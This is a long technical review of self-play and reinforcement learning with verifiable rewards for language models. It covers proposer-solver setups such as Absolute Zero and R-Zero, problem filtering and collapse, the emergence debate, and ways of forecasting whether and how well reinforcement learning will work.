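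Evenly matched players can still produce games that contain nothing worth learning. In StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army over thousands of actions, two novices who never build an advanced army can't learn how to use one. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) therefore began by imitating human games, as the Minecraft models did. It then trained through self-play, during which its developers kept it close to human play, and it reached the game's top league.

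### Setting problems instead of playing games

A proposer and a solver play an asymmetric game, and no fixed rules guarantee that their exchanges make sense. The proposer has to write valid problems, meaning problems with a definite answer. The solver has to get some of them right, but not all. There also has to be a way to establish the right answer.

Weaknesses in validity and difficulty multiply. If 20 percent of proposals are valid and 10 percent of the valid ones are suitably difficult, 1,000 proposals yield 20 useful problems. If both shares are 1 percent, it takes 10,000 proposals on average to get one.

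### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python to check both the problems and the answers. A single language model plays both roles. One round goes like this:

1. The model sees a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on the two runs. Otherwise the output completes the problem.
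3. The model tries to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If a share $r$ of its attempts succeed, the proposer earns $1-r$, but it earns nothing when $r$ is 0 or 1.
5. Training updates the model on both roles, and valid problems go into a store for later rounds.

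The store began with one trivial program that returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

The proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely gets right. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875. If the solver fails all eight, the proposer receives nothing, which happens 92 percent of the time when a problem's true success rate is 1 percent. The proposer therefore receives little reward on average for problems far beyond the solver's ability.

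These are average scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training problems:

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Among the Qwen models, the gain rose with size, but even the smallest one improved. The two larger models had the same starting score but gained different amounts, so again the starting score did not reflect everything that mattered for training. On problems like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the others kept improving. Llama's small gain probably has little to do with self-play, since ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems added only 4.5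 points.

Programming skill seems to matter more than the starting score in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in code began 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. This may be because the model learns everything else in this setup by writing and analyzing programs.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve problems, not to write them. The average score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4, so the base model could already write useful problems. The score fell more, by 3.0 points, when the model wasn't shown earlier problems, perhaps because the new ones were less varied.

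### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; a different Huang from the earlier studies) used majority votes as the answers to problems that Python can't check. It started with two copies of a base model and trained one as the proposer and the other as the solver.

In each round, the proposer first gets five training updates. It writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of those answers match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

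$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the method keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these for 15 updates, with its own majority answers as the answer key.

In a game, a 50 percent success rate means that the opponent is equally strong. Here, 50 percent agreement can mean that a problem is suitably hard, but also that it is ambiguous or has no right answer. Discarding problems with very low agreement removes some of the bad ones. Skipping this step lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7.

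The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 53.6 | not reported |

R-Zero's smallest model gained the most, the opposite of the pattern in Absolute Zero. This is also surprising because Roy and colleagues' model of similar size collapsed when it trained on its own votes. That model had a fixed set of problems, whereas R-Zero's proposer adjusts the difficulty to the solver. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two models come from different generations of Qwen and some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly.

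Training the proposer mattered more in *R-Zero* than in Absolute Zero. According to the *R-Zero* project page, problems from an untrained proposer raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score only to 44.4, compared with 48.1 after the first full round.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models decline later. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the smallest model's scores in the first two rounds differ by only 0.2 points and the next-smallest model's are practically equal. Both of these models declined clearly in round 3, and the 4-billion-parameter model did in round 4.

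The accuracy of the majority answers used as labels, as judged by a Gemini model, hardly depended on model size. For the three smaller models, it was between 69 and 71 percent after the first round and between 42 and 45 percent after the fourth. A stronger solver could answer the same problems more reliably, but its proposer gives it harder ones, which cancels the advantage. Wrong labels can't fully explain when the decline starts, since the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round 3 with the least accurate labels of the three models.

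When one model played both roles, the labels were less accurate from the start and performance fell after the first round. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its answers come from Python.

### Running out of new problems

R-Zero's penalty for repetition covers only the current batch, so the proposer can reuse problems from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so it misses problems that look different but are solved the same way. For example, the proposer can turn a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

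Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, used GPT-4o to identify duplicates among R-Zero's problems and found that the share repeating earlier ones rose from 71 to 84 percent. In their runs, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 in round 3 to 42.9 in round 5, nearly back to its starting score. The 8-billion-parameter model's score also fell, but only to 53.1, well above its starting score of 49.2.

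Their remedy translates each problem into a short program that solves it, compares these programs, and penalizes the proposer for problems that resemble any it has proposed before. It also mixes old problems into the solver's training to prevent forgetting. With these changes, both models improved in all five rounds, reaching 52.6 and 56.5. Much of R-Zero's decline therefore came from a flaw in the method that affected both sizes, rather than from a lack of competence in the smaller model.

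Even much stronger models write a narrow range of problems when they have no examples to start from. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. The estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, compared with 20.0 for just 175 instructions from an existing collection. Starting from the whole collection raised the figure to 29.1. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly gives R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples, and trains the solver on moderately difficult problems, both human-written and generated.

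### Filtering the problems

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-play depends more on the reward or on which problems enter training. It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a setup like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts a program's output. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, anything in a readable format could enter training.

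They also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned reward when the solver failed, with the right answer coming either from Python or from the proposer's own claim. To rule out quirks of Python, they repeated the experiment in a made-up language with 15 operators, in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. The table gives final accuracy in percent:

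| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's answer key | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67 | 63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2 | 38 |
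| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7 | 18 |

With the filter on, every combination of rewards worked in Python. With it off, none did.

Bad problems can do harm when the reward is agreement among the solver's attempts. The solver can then earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, which is easiest on ambiguous problems. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed nearly all the time and were nearly always wrong. Once all the attempts agree, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the model stays in that state.

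Rewarding the true output fails in Python for another reason. Some programs print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run, and others depend on how the computer displays decimals. A sensible answer to such a program may count as wrong, so the reward carries little information. The made-up language doesn't have these ambiguities, and runs that rewarded the true output there stayed near the starting score without a filter. The claim that no reward can replace the filter therefore holds for Python but not for every environment. The gains in the made-up language are less certain, because its test had only 150 problems and a standard error of about 4 points.

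The filter worked with agreement rewards, but the model still had outside help, because Python was used to ensure that an answer existed, though not to give it to the solver. The runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. They lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues saw a carefully tuned run on majority votes collapse only at about step 1,000.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement, the collapse in Python was faster if the proposer had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches a shared answer sooner. This may not be a general rule, because in the made-up language the run with access to the true outputs ended higher, at 38 percent compared with 18.

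They then gradually loosened the filter, letting through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed, and rewarded the solver for agreement. Problems appeared in training at a much lower share than in the test scores. When the filter let through 5 percent of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent when the filter let through 20 percent of the bad programs, but dropped to 0.4 percent when it let through 40 percent.

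Even this collapse was hard to see in an average over several kinds of test. The average was still slightly above its starting value when the filter let through 40 percent of the bad programs, and fell below that value only at 70 percent. Anyone monitoring such a loop would notice the problem much earlier by comparing agreement to true accuracy than by following a broad benchmark.

In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps, then let through 5 percent of the bad programs. Accuracy fell to 42 percent by step 450, compared with 67 percent for a run with a strict filter throughout. Oddly, letting through 5 percent from the beginning did much less damage, perhaps partly because of chance differences between runs.

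Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's outputs still passed the strict filter as new training problems. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Loosening the filter didn't help, because the main shortage was of problems at the right difficulty.

### Does self-play get past the base model?

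A model that writes its own problems could in principle keep gaining new abilities. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, looked for signs of this by measuring pass@k for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models trained with Absolute Zero. As in Yue and colleagues' experiments on ordinary RLVR, the trained models did better than the base models with a few attempts per problem but worse with many.

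The trained model's shortfall with many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve the variety of a model's solutions better than ordinary RLVR. But the trained model showed no sign of solving problems that the base model can't solve with any practical number of attempts.

Chae and colleagues also argue theoretically that self-play can't give probability to solutions outside the base model's support. But the base model gives every string some probability, so the limit that matters in practice is its effective support, meaning the solutions it has a realistic chance of producing. Training can extend that, as it did with Yuan and colleagues' nested functions. The pass@k results are better evidence than the theoretical argument, though they cover only one method and two sizes of one model family.

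### Collapse without a proposer

Some of the instability in self-play also occurs when the problems are fixed and the checker is reliable. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, using a grader that marked solutions right or wrong. The main algorithm was REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO.

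In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the problems and the reward stayed the same. Lin thinks training first strengthened the model's useful habits and then narrowed its behavior to brittle ones. A penalty for changing the parameters too much didn't prevent the drop.

Lin then ran sequences of ten training periods with 20 steps each. With REINFORCE, the smaller model ended at an average pass@1 of 4.9 percent and the larger at 11.8 percent. With GRPO, the larger model ended at 20.7 percent, but it still lost about 17 points from its peak within each period, as much as with REINFORCE. Stopping each REINFORCE period soon after the expected peak gave 22.2 percent. Combining early stopping with GRPO gave only 17.0 percent on average, because one of three runs crashed in its last period.

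A decline during self-play therefore doesn't by itself show that the proposer wrote bad problems or that the labels were wrong. A control run with fixed problems and a real grader would help separate these causes.

### Search agents and open-ended tasks

More recent systems extend self-play to models that use tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching. The proposer writes questions and answers, varying how many linked searches each question needs, and the solver trains on them with GRPO. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it toward questions that need more searches. The system uses no human-written training questions, but it relies on an external search environment, much as Absolute Zero relies on Python. *Agent0* likewise starts two agents from the same base model and gives them tools, so tasks can involve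 several steps.

Creative writing and scientific hypotheses have no answer checker comparable to Python. Yu and colleagues surveyed the self-play literature and found it concentrated in areas where answers are easy to check. They also tested how well models choose the better of two responses when length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With written criteria for each question, both reached about 75 percent. A proposer and solver trained on judgments made without such criteria would mostly learn to write in the style the judge prefers.

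### Thresholds and shared instabilities

A model needs some minimum ability to write valid problems, since one that can't write a working program can't start Absolute Zero, but the experiments don't show where that minimum lies. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model in R-Zero could write problems that it learned from, and the smallest model in Absolute Zero was already a specialist in code. Coding models had an advantage and larger models gained more, which shows that competence matters but suggests that its effect is gradual. Repetition, by contrast, limited the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models alike.

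Finding the right difficulty should be easier in self-play than with a fixed set of problems, because the proposer can always generate a simpler problem. In Li and colleagues' runs, the solver's success rate on each new set of problems stayed between 47 and 51 percent for five rounds. The exact target success rate doesn't seem critical. When Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a proposer reward that peaks at 50 percent success, as in R-Zero, accuracy fell by 2 percent.

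When Python checks the answers, the check is equally reliable for weak and strong solvers. Majority votes on a fixed set of problems are less reliable if the model is weak, as the collapse of Roy and colleagues' smallest model showed. In R-Zero, however, the labels got worse at nearly the same rate for every model size tested. More capable models would therefore still need an outside check, or a limit on how hard the problems become.

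None of these studies ran the same self-play method on successive checkpoints of a single model while recording what share of the proposed problems were valid. That experiment could show whether self-play has a sharp threshold, and whether that threshold depends on the model's ability to write problems or to solve them.

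## Whether onset is gradual or abrupt

Gains from self-play seem to rise steadily with the model's competence, while some reinforcement learning runs seem to switch abruptly from failure to success. A calculation for questions with two possible answers shows how small, gradual differences between base models can become very large after training.

### The simplest case

Suppose a model can give one correct answer and one wrong one, and gives the correct one with probability $p$. A single logit $z$ sets this probability, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Exact policy gradient moves $z$ at a rate equal to that slope. The effect on $p$ is the rate of change of $z$ multiplied by the same slope, so

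$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\cdot\frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of $p$ is there because the model has to sample the correct answer before training can reward it. The other is there because a small change in the logit hardly affects a tiny probability. Integrating gives the time needed to reach 50 percent from a starting rate $p_0$:

$$T = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

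For a weak model the first term dominates, so the take-off time is about $1/p_0$. A model that starts at 0.1 percent spends nearly all of that time looking as if it can't learn:

| Time | 0 | 501 | 905 | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Now stop every run after 1,100 units of time and vary the starting rate:

| Starting rate | Success rate after 1,100 units |
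|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 0.08% | 0.65% |
| 0.09% | 5.2% |
| 0.10% | 98.7% |

At this budget, there is a sharp threshold at a starting rate just above 0.09 percent, even though the equation is continuous. With a larger budget, the model that starts at 0.05 percent would also improve rapidly, at about 2,014 units. Doubling the budget roughly halves the starting rate a model needs.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived equations of this kind for small decision problems and compared them with supervised learning. In supervised learning, the training example always supplies the correct answer, which removes one factor of $p$ and leaves $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$. A model that starts at 0.1 percent reaches 50 percent in 7.9 units of time, and one that starts at 0.05 percent needs 8.6. The abrupt onset therefore comes from the model having to generate its own training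 data.

Onset should be somewhat more gradual with GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the speed of learning proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. Halving a small starting success rate then lengthens the wait by about 41 percent instead of doubling it. But this assumes very large groups. When $p$ is far below $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, almost every group has no correct answers, and a lone success gets the same advantage however small $p$ is. The speed is then proportional to $p^2$ again.

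*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) starts from a different idealized update, in which the success rate grows in proportion to $p$ per useful step. Counting the rollouts needed to find a success again gives a factor of $p^2$. In the paper's experiments on Countdown and multiplication puzzles, GRPO raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 2.5 percent to about 74 percent within roughly 200 steps. Giving more weight to problems with low success rates eventually brought it to about 80 percent. Although 2.5 percent is a low benchmark score, it is a high starting rate for this purpose, since finding a success takes only $1/p_0 = 40$ rollouts on average.

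### Chance near the threshold

The equation describes an average over endless samples, but a real run near the threshold may depend on a few dozen lucky attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. If the key keeps failing, the lock has probably changed and the player should switch to another tool. The researchers controlled how often the base model would try a timely switch by varying how often the training games showed one.

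They then applied a version of GRPO and checked nine kinds of obstacle. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine, 53 for all of them, and 19 for some. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch when the training games had included the switch in one of 23 relevant decisions, but none of 90 did when the games had included it in at most one of 232.

That looks like a wall, but a larger budget removed it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level took off. Before training, the researchers could predict the odds from the base model alone, using the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win:

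| Expected successful groups | Share of runs that take off |
|---|---|
| About 10 | 10% |
| About 35 | 50% |
| About 80 | 90% |

Near the threshold, a training run almost always succeeds or fails completely, but the chance that it succeeds rises gradually over an eightfold range in the expected number of groups. When successes are rare, that number is proportional to the base model's success rate, so the chance also rises over an eightfold range in the base model's competence.

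Counting groups instead of successful attempts also explains why large groups did worse. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little to the first. The earlier calculation, in which group size hardly mattered, assumed successes were so rare that a group would seldom contain two. The number of groups needed changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, so 35 is not a general constant. The largest model had only 85 million parameters.

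How abrupt a benchmark average looks depends on how much its problems have in common. Suppose the starting success rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in a million and one in ten, and the model learns each problem separately. Doubling every rate moves only about 6 percent of the problems past the threshold, so the average rises gradually. When one skill is enough to solve all the problems, by contrast, they cross the threshold together. In the tool puzzles, the model learned a general rule and applied it to every obstacle. In one run, the success of that rule raised the switching rate by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where the model had never tried the switch during training.

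### Reinforcement learning on pretraining checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for the onset in an ordinary language model. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 20 percent of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then applied GRPO to each checkpoint until its scores stopped improving.

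On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens from about 2 percent to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The onset was much earlier than in Mao and colleagues' experiment, where a larger model gained almost nothing after 34 billion tokens. The two experiments used different tasks and training lengths, but they also used different text. After 4 billion tokens, Bansal and colleagues' model had already trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics.

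The 18 percent comes from a favorable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds produced large gains and others produced none. According to a companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best. If each run has a one-in-four chance of producing large gains, at least one of four will do so 68 percent of the time, so reporting the best run makes the onset look earlier than reporting the average would.

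A lack of early successes probably doesn't fully explain why the runs failed. At a success rate of 2 percent, a group of 32 rollouts contains a success 48 percent of the time, so a batch of 512 questions would produce about 240 useful groups in the first step. The true number may be lower, because Bansal and colleagues measured the 2 percent with eight worked examples in the prompt. A good and a bad seed at 4 billion tokens also had nearly identical rewards during training, but on held-out problems the bad seed's reward only reached 10 percent, which is what correct formatting alone earns. The blog post suggests that such runs learn superficial patterns. The model may also have memorized answers, since training went through the same questions ten times. Either way, the runs seem to have failed because of what the reward reinforced, which can't be seen from the number of successes.

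On MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems, reinforcement learning added 5 to 10 points but still scored below SFT. When Bansal and colleagues pretrained a larger, 4-billion-parameter model on the same text, scores rose both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from it was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining increased the gain substantially, and reinforcement learning then matched SFT. Over a billion of those tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the extra text was close to what the test required.

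Reinforcement learning applied directly to the checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When applied after SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues therefore suspect that the amplification other researchers report comes from the earlier SFT. But their evidence stops at 32 attempts, and some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained versions.

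### Does more sampling help?

Bansal and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per question made no difference to the final result, even though more sampling should get a weak model past a threshold if the threshold is only a matter of budget. They used easy questions, which the base model solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, to imitate late checkpoints, and hard questions, which it solved in at most 8, to imitate early ones. For each kind, training on 10,000 questions led to similar final scores with 5 or 64 rollouts per question. Larger groups of rollouts needed fewer questions to reach those scores, while smaller groups needed less computation, especially on the hard questions.

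The hard questions may have been too easy to reveal a purely budget-based threshold, so this result is weaker evidence against one than it first seems. If the model solves a question once in 64 attempts, a group of five attempts has a 7.6 percent chance of containing a success. A single pass over ten thousand such questions would yield about 760 groups with at least one success, so both settings were well above any threshold of the kind found in the tool puzzles. The researchers also trained until the scores leveled off, and in the two-answer model every starting point above zero leads to the same result if training lasts long enough. A test of the threshold would need much rarer successes and a fixed budget.

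It is harder to explain why early checkpoints leveled off at much lower scores than later ones. If prior competence affected only the waiting time, long training would bring them all to the same level. Perhaps the early runs hadn't finished and were still on a long plateau, like the one in Sun and colleagues' coding experiment. Reinforcement learning may also have been unable to teach mathematics that the checkpoints hadn't yet learned from text, which would fit the benefit of the extra 10 billion tokens. Or the early checkpoints may have settled on poor methods, as the failed seeds seem to have done. Much longer runs on fresh questions would test the first explanation. If either of the others is right, longer training can make up for only part of what a weak model lacks.

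### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether skills appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

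Wei and colleagues also used the term "emergent" for techniques that help only above some scale, an idea close to a trainability threshold. In one example, fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. They add that another group soon got the technique to work on smaller models with a different architecture, so that threshold, too, depended on more than size.

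Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured them. As in the earlier calculation for long tasks, a steady rise in per-digit accuracy looks like a sudden gain if only a perfect answer counts. When they rescored the same GPT-3 answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, they found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

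The choice of metric explains only some cases of abrupt onset. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that performance on some tasks began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites other sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, prompts and test subsets, and if a mechanism explains it.

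Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (not the Zhao of Absolute Zero), offer an explanation that resembles the results from the tool puzzles. They trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, depending on whether they could add the longer numbers. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. No seed succeeded below a certain size, which was well short of the size at which most did.

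The argument about metrics applies only partly to trainability. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored fixed answers, which changed the graph but not the models. In RLVR, the model also learns from the pass-or-fail score. The two models that end at 0.11 and 98.7 percent in the calculation above are different, and changing the metric would not remove that difference. Partial credit can remove a threshold if the developer uses it during training, but the training then produces a different model.

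With a single seed, researchers can't tell whether a model is below the threshold or was just unlucky. The choice of what to plot also affects how abrupt the onset looks. The score of one run at one budget jumps where the time to take-off and the share of successful runs change smoothly.

DeepSeek's early failures and later successes involved models so far apart in size that a gradual onset could have produced the same results. Testing closely spaced checkpoints, with several seeds and more than one budget for each, would show whether the onset is gradual or abrupt. Bansal and colleagues had closely spaced checkpoints but reported the best of a few seeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied seeds and budgets systematically, but in models thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek's.

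## Forecasting a threshold from below it

Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer whose model still fails at a task would like to know whether training will work at all, how well the model will score afterward, and which problems it will learn to solve. If the model already earns some reward, researchers can predict its final score fairly well and, to some extent, which problems it will learn to solve. Predicting whether training will start to work is harder, because a model below the threshold often has a measured success rate of zero.

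### What zero successes show

A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any success rate that would make such a streak less than 5 percent likely. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 128 failures in 128 attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent.

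Training can begin at success rates that a small test would probably miss. A model that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time has a 54 percent chance of producing at least one success in a batch of 768 rollouts, so about every other training step would include one. A test of 128 attempts would find no success 88 percent of the time. Ruling out a 0.1 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, which is nearly 40 percent of the rollouts in a 1,000-step training run. At that rate, the full run would produce about eight successes. When successes are this rare, starting the run may not take much more compute than the test.

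A tester can pool attempts at different problems to put an upper limit on a model's average success rate. If a model fails 64 times on each of 150 problems, its average on those problems is probably below 0.03 percent. The limit applies only to those problems. Qu's Gemma model failed every attempt in this same test but could already solve a few of its training problems.

Training runs provide even less evidence about a single problem. A formula in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) implies that if a model has a 90 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 93 percent of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues trained a small Qwen model five times on 1,023 mathematics problems. Of the hard problems, 218 earned no reward in at least one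 run, but the model solved 116 of these at least once when later given 128 attempts at each.

Lists of hard problems are unreliable for the same reason. Chakma and colleagues estimate that if the same model were tested twice to make two lists, with eight attempts per problem each time, only 63 percent of the problems on either list would be on both. Reaching 80 percent would take about 40 attempts per problem, and 90 percent about 242.

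A few successes don't guarantee progress either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which models earn rewards in training but hardly improve, even when the researchers control how many successes each batch contains. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, models did improve on these problems, but only about a third as fast as on problems in the "learnable" group. More than a fifth of the slower problems had produced at least as many useful groups as the average learnable problem, so something other than the number of successes must have slowed progress on them. In the two-digit problem, too, models with nearly equal rewards ended up with very different methods.

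### From rare successes to a forecast

If testers know what a correct attempt looks like, they can calculate its probability instead of waiting for the model to produce one. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did this for the tool puzzles, where the right switch could be as rare as one in 100,000 decisions. They read the probability of the switch directly from the model's output, then calculated the expected number of successful groups in each run.

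Their curve for the odds of a take-off fits well. For the 20 runs with four or eight times the normal budget, it gives 15.1 take-offs, and 15 occurred. However, those 20 were among the 400 runs used to fit the curve, so this was not a forecast of new results. In a stricter test, the researchers predicted the results of each training recipe from the other recipes alone. This worked for recipes between those already tried, such as an intermediate learning rate, but failed for lower learning rates and for new model sizes. Forecasting a larger model from small ones requires predicting for a new model size.

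The success rate is harder to calculate for ordinary language, because a problem has many correct solutions. The probability of one known solution is a lower limit on the success rate, but it is usually too low to be useful. If a model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 90 percent, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

Step-by-step handoff tests may be more practical. Qu's test, in which a model has to finish a correct solution from its first $t$ steps, gives a *handoff curve* when the tester varies $t$. For the earlier 50-step task with a reliability of 0.8 per step, it would look like this:

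| Steps supplied | Steps left | Chance of finishing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 33% |
| 40 | 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 50 | 0.0014% |

A tester could measure the first three rows with a few thousand attempts, notice that ten more steps make success about nine times less likely, and extrapolate to the last row. Measuring the last row directly would take about 70,000 attempts per success on average.

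The extrapolation assumes that the early steps are no harder than the late ones. In mathematics, the early steps often include the choice of method, so giving them to the model may remove most of the difficulty. The curve would then drop sharply near $t = 0$, where successes are too rare to measure, and the forecast would be too optimistic. The tester also needs a correct solution to start from.

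Qu recommends making these measurements and setting the cutoffs between regimes before seeing the training results. Qu's experiment tested pass@k and the separate skills but not the handoff curve, so how well the curve forecasts is still unknown.

### Predicting the final score

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives the most systematic forecast of scores after reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a solution only if every move was right. The experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

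The researchers summarize the results with this formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the score after reinforcement learning, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning. The first term is the score at a reference amount of computation, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in $C$.

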